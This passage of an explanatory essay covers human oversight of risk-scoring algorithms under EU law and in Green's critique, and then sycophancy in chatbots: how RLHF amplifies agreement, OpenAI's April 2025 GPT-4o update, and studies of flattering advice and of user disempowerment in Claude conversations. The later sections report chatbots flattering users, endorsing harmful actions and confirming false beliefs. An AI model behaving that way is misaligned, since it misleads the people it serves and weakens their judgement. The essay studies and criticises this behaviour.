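Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. In principle, this covers two of the conditions that may have helped in Pennsylvania. An official who needs permission for every override may lack authority, and one with 90 seconds per file may lack support. But the article sets no minimum time per case and no limit on caseloads.

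Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and specifies that nobody has to guarantee any particular level. The EU's stated reasons were that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

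The same regulation left Articles 14 and 26 as they were but postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Who must act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as police risk assessment | Mainly providers (14) and deployers (26) | From 2 December 2027 |
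| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | The same | From 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use when these dates arrive are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If VioGén counts as high-risk AI and its design stays the same, Articles 14 and 26 may not bind the Spanish police until then.

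The bigger difficulty is that awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. In experiments, warnings and instructions to verify have not removed the bias, and the doctors in Lahore, who had 20 hours of training, still became less accurate when the advice was wrong. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, but it does not require anyone to test the overseers by planting wrong scores and counting how many they catch. The 2026 regulation tells the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could recommend such a test.

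### When a score is already a decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), takes a different approach. Since May 2018, its Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the outcome.

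The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could pay someone to click "approve" and then argue that a human had decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

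The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the lender doesn't know how the score is calculated, and SCHUFA, which does, would not count as having made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

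Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what people do with it, however their role is officially described. But the ruling sets no percentage at which a score becomes a decision, and no minimum amount of checking for a reviewer. It also doesn't directly govern VioGén, because a separate EU directive with similar restrictions covers data that police use to prevent and investigate crime. Neither the ruling nor the directive applies to Allegheny County.

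The ruling should not be reduced to a simple test of how often people agree with a score. Some official guidance already warns that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. An agency could pass such a test by telling staff to overrule one score in five. Suppose that the scores are right 90% of the time, that staff choose at random which ones to overrule, and that they are right 75% of the time when they work out a case alone. By the earlier formula, accuracy would fall from 90% to 87%, even though the review would look more independent.

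### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm by making people trust systems they should not. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

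Green argues that none of the three approaches works well. A token reviewer is enough to satisfy the first. The second assumes that officials can tell good scores from bad ones, but most studies find that they do this poorly. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges often detained defendants an algorithm had recommended releasing, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The third usually involves explaining the algorithm and telling people not to depend on it, but neither has reliably improved their decisions.

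Green also argues that a law requiring oversight gives false reassurance if the oversight doesn't catch errors. An agency can buy a tool because it predicts better than staff do, then answer complaints about the tool by pointing to the staff who check it, so the staff take the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies that supplied the technology also blamed the officers. The detectives could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the software, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

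Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court approved the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and in that case the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify using it.

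Green proposes instead that institutions show that oversight works before they depend on it. An agency would first publish a justification explaining why an algorithm suits the decision and how accurate and fair it is. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to test how well they do this, first with lay volunteers and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the tool.

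The evidence from Allegheny County is a partial exception to Green's pessimism, as Green acknowledges, but it doesn't refute the argument. The county had told the public that the tool would have few harmful side effects because staff would use their own judgement. Fortunately, the fault left the original records intact. If the records had also been wrong, the screeners would have had much less to base their judgement on. A test before the launch, with some deliberately false scores, could have shown how far the county was justified in relying on its screeners.

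Spain could run such a test now without putting anyone at risk. Officers would assess closed cases, some with the correct score and others with one that researchers had lowered by a level. The ministry would learn how often officers raise a score that is too low, which can't be inferred from the 95% figure. Officers who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual, so the result would probably overstate how often they correct low scores in their normal work.

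Requiring proof first also has a drawback. Unaided officials make mistakes too, and nobody requires them to prove their accuracy before they start work. If a tool would direct investigations to the children in most danger, a two-year approval process delays that benefit. Green replies that an agency can improve its work in other ways while it waits. A small trial with close monitoring may be a reasonable compromise for a tool that seems promising.

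### Accountability and appeal

Another reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A named official can explain a decision to the person it affects and consider facts that no form covers, and a court can examine what that official did. In the Spanish ruling of 2020, the judges could hold the state responsible because officers had a duty to assess the danger to the woman and had made no further inquiries. These benefits remain even if human reviewers do not, on average, make scores more accurate.

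This is a good reason to keep a responsible person involved, but in a different job from the one most officials now have. Someone who approves hundreds of scores a day will rarely meet the people concerned or hear anything new. An appeal gives the reviewer new information and a specific objection to consider. The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, since otherwise they can only take the blame for it.

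Green objects to appeals because they come after the harm. Many people don't know they can ask for a review or can't afford to pursue one, and the process can be slow. A delay may be tolerable for a refused loan, which a bank can still grant a month later, but a woman whose risk score is too low may be attacked before anyone hears her appeal.

Discussing the risk indicators with a woman is most useful before the police finalise her assessment. The current protocol requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the most important indicators behind it, but they may wait until the first follow-up assessment, which can be two weeks after the original one. If they went through the indicators with her before she left the station, she could point out an earlier threat that the form had missed. A second officer reading the same form could not know about that threat.

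## Chatbots that agree too readily: what developers choose to reward

Police officers and child-protection screeners work under rules, and a colleague can look at the same file. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner has neither safeguard. The chatbot gets only one side of the story, and how the developer trained it largely determines whether it questions that account.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was far more likely to list a doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them first. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested, and traced it partly to a training method that relies on people's ratings.

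### How approval becomes agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. If raters pick the agreeable answer slightly too often, the reward model scores agreement too highly, and the chatbot agrees more.

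Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. In a simplified version, a user states a false belief, and raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one prefer the agreeing one with probability w. Let k be the strength of the training. The odds that the chatbot agrees with the error then become

new odds = old odds × [w/(1 − w)]^k

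Suppose the chatbot agreed with the error 30% of the time before this training, and raters prefer agreement 55% of the time. Agreement rises to 34% at k = 1, 54% at k = 5 and 76% at k = 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore make agreement the chatbot's usual behaviour. If w is below one half, the same training makes the chatbot correct people more often. If the chatbot never agreed with the error before training, its odds of agreeing stay at zero.

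Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward model gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

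How strongly people prefer agreement is less clear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. But agreement is often right, and the preference was often strongest where the user's claim deserved it.

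The preference for agreeable answers also depended on who was rating and why. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, visitors to a public site that ranks chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Raters recruited from five countries for a project to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by changing who rates the answers and what instructions they receive.

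Replacing the raters with an AI does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write marking instructions for desirable qualities. Its instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. The researchers then trained a small model separately on the instructions for each of 20 qualities. In every case, the model agreed inappropriately more often than a copy trained to do the opposite, by an average of 3 points. However, the researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results.

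### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more detailed (Willison, 2025). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an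 early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Before the release, the automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable figures and the testers' impressions, and launched the update because the users had responded well.

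The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training. If people like being agreed with, that preference will raise an agreeable model's score both in training and in the trial. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number alone would justify.

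By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update had been fully available for about three days.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch even when user trials look good. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. These rules address the mistake OpenAI described, but they depend on managers being willing to delay a product that users like.

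### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models responded to 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements that mentioned harmful or dishonest actions. The forum's users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions.

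Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets, because people endorsed none of the forum posts and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. People endorsed 39% of the actions in the general requests, so the models would have endorsed about 87%. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which were most of the replies to general requests. Cheng and colleagues had reported 50% in an October 2025 preprint, where the models also endorsed actions more often than people did when replies were counted in other ways.

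The version in *Science* has three experiments, one more than the preprint. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where the forum had blamed them, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people described a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The table shows the differences in average ratings between people who received supportive replies and those who received critical ones.

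| | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the first and third experiments, people trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. A friendlier tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that the reply came from a person made no difference either, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect anyone.

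Like the second Lahore trial, these experiments had no neutral condition, so the gaps combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot criticised everyone, including people who had no reason to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of poor judgement because the forum's verdict provided an outside standard, although only that of one American-dominated website.

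The participants also only stated what they intended to do. The closest measure of behaviour was a message they wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often chatbots mislead people outside experiments. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for three ways a conversation could weaken a person's control over their own life: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements, or taking over actions that ought to express their values. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such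 as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude had confirmed that the user was the target of a surveillance plot or had a divine mission. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

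The false belief usually came from the user. Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement in the next message. In other conversations, people asked what to text a partner and sent Claude's wording unchanged. Some came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma, McCain and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. But ratings were well below average when users had followed Claude's advice and acted against their own values, probably because the researchers recognised many of these cases by the user's regret. People seem to give low ratings when they notice harm, but someone who has come to believe in a plot against them doesn't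 notice any, and may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed that belief.

Transcripts can't show how much harm followed. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell whether someone acted on the advice or regretted it a month later. They therefore mostly report a *potential* for disempowerment. They also can't know what the person would have believed without Claude. Someone convinced of a plot may have been just as convinced before the conversation.

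The AI's ratings are approximate. They were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because the chatbot changed, because people confided in it more, or because different people were leaving ratings.

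### When satisfaction is the wrong measure

A company that compares two versions of a chatbot by user ratings may therefore choose the one that is worse for its users' judgement. The same conflict appeared in the meal experiment, where people tended to do best with the interfaces they liked least. The conflict can be more serious with a chatbot, because the ratings may also be used in training, which can make each new version a little more agreeable than the last.

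The conflict isn't inevitable. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Selecting answers this way neither increased nor substantially reduced the share of disempowering answers. This is better than one would expect from the raw thumbs-up ratings, but the standard training signal still offered little protection.

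### Changing the reward and testing the result

The most direct remedy is to change what the training rewards. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising answers that agree with a false claim, subtracting just enough points to cancel the raters' preference for agreement. In the earlier example, the chatbot would still agree with the error 30% of the time, however strong the training, because the penalty prevents an increase but doesn't correct what was there before. It also requires software that can detect both that an answer agrees with a claim and that the claim is false, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for an account of a quarrel. Shapira and colleagues have proved that their penalty changes the model as little as possible, but have not trained a chatbot with it.

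Using software to analyse a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of those in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, its newly released model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often in such guidance as Opus 4.6, and less often on other subjects too. This is the most encouraging result for any remedy, although the company tested its own product and measured what the chatbot wrote, not whether users made better decisions.

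Tests before release can show whether such training has worked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages containing doubtful claims, each annotated with how much agreement it deserved. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so chatbots do not have to be sycophantic. But tests that leave out information about the user can miss part of the problem. Adding a one-paragraph user profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o mini. Many chatbots now store such information. The profiles were artificial, so the increase in daily use could be larger or smaller.

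Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such audits because they doubt companies will give up a feature that attracts users. The requirement would help most in situations like the one OpenAI faced in April 2025, when the only evidence against a popular update was that a few testers felt uneasy about it.

### Changing what the user sees

A chatbot can also state its uncertainty. In the Claude conversations, the second most common source of distorted beliefs was false precision, such as an exact probability for something nobody could know. A chatbot that has read only one person's account of a marriage can't know what the other person feels, and could say so. Sharma, McCain and colleagues observed this problem but didn't test this solution. Cheng's participants often took neutral replies as approval, so a vague "it's hard to say" may not be enough. A reply that names the missing information,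 such as "You haven't told me why she was angry", is harder to mistake for support.

That sentence also directs attention to the other person, whom the flattering replies in Cheng's experiments mentioned significantly less often than the critical ones did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends. If so, a chatbot could help by asking how the other person would describe the quarrel. But their analysis was exploratory, and the critical replies also differed in other ways, most importantly by telling people they were wrong.

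User settings are the easiest remedy to offer and probably the weakest. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised a choice of personalities, and users could already give ChatGPT their own instructions. Like the learning modes that pupils can switch off, a frank mode works only for people who want it. In the Meta test, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed receptive. Users who dislike disagreement are unlikely to choose a setting that contradicts them, and some would choose one that flatters them more.

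The Decoder, a technology news site, points out in its report on the Claude study that reducing sycophancy would not solve everything. Many users asked for a script or a verdict and willingly handed over the decision. Even a frank message that a chatbot writes for someone to send to their sister may not be what that person would have wanted to say.

### The case against a chatbot that argues

A developer could overcorrect by making a chatbot too quick to disagree. Suppose one in ten of users' claims is wrong, and the chatbot challenges 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. In 100 claims, it would raise six justified objections and nine unjustified ones. Users would soon learn to ignore its objections, as clinicians learn to ignore alarms that are often false.

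There is also a moral objection. Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue that an AI can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even when this is meant to help. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. A person who has thought for months about leaving a job may want help with the resignation letter, and a chatbot that keeps questioning the decision treats them like a child. The researchers add that when someone is in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before getting them to think for themselves.

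Making a chatbot less flattering could drive users away, but it is unclear how many would leave. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* lists less sycophancy as an improvement over earlier models. Newgas, in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, recalls that many users complained and asked for the old model back. But Newgas also blames a botched launch that left people with lower usage limits and less capable models, so the complaints don't show how much they missed the flattery. In Cheng's experiments, people had a fairly modest preference for the flattering AI, and the alternative was instructed to condemn them. A chatbot that disagreed only when it had a reason might lose far fewer users.

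The paternalism objection is stronger against a chatbot that tells people how to live than against one that questions a fact or points out a gap in the story. In the Claude study, a conversation counted as harmless to the user's moral judgement if the chatbot offered several perspectives and helped the person work out what they valued. If a user asked whether to leave a partner, a chatbot could say plainly which part of the account seems doubtful and what the partner might reply, and leave the decision to the user.
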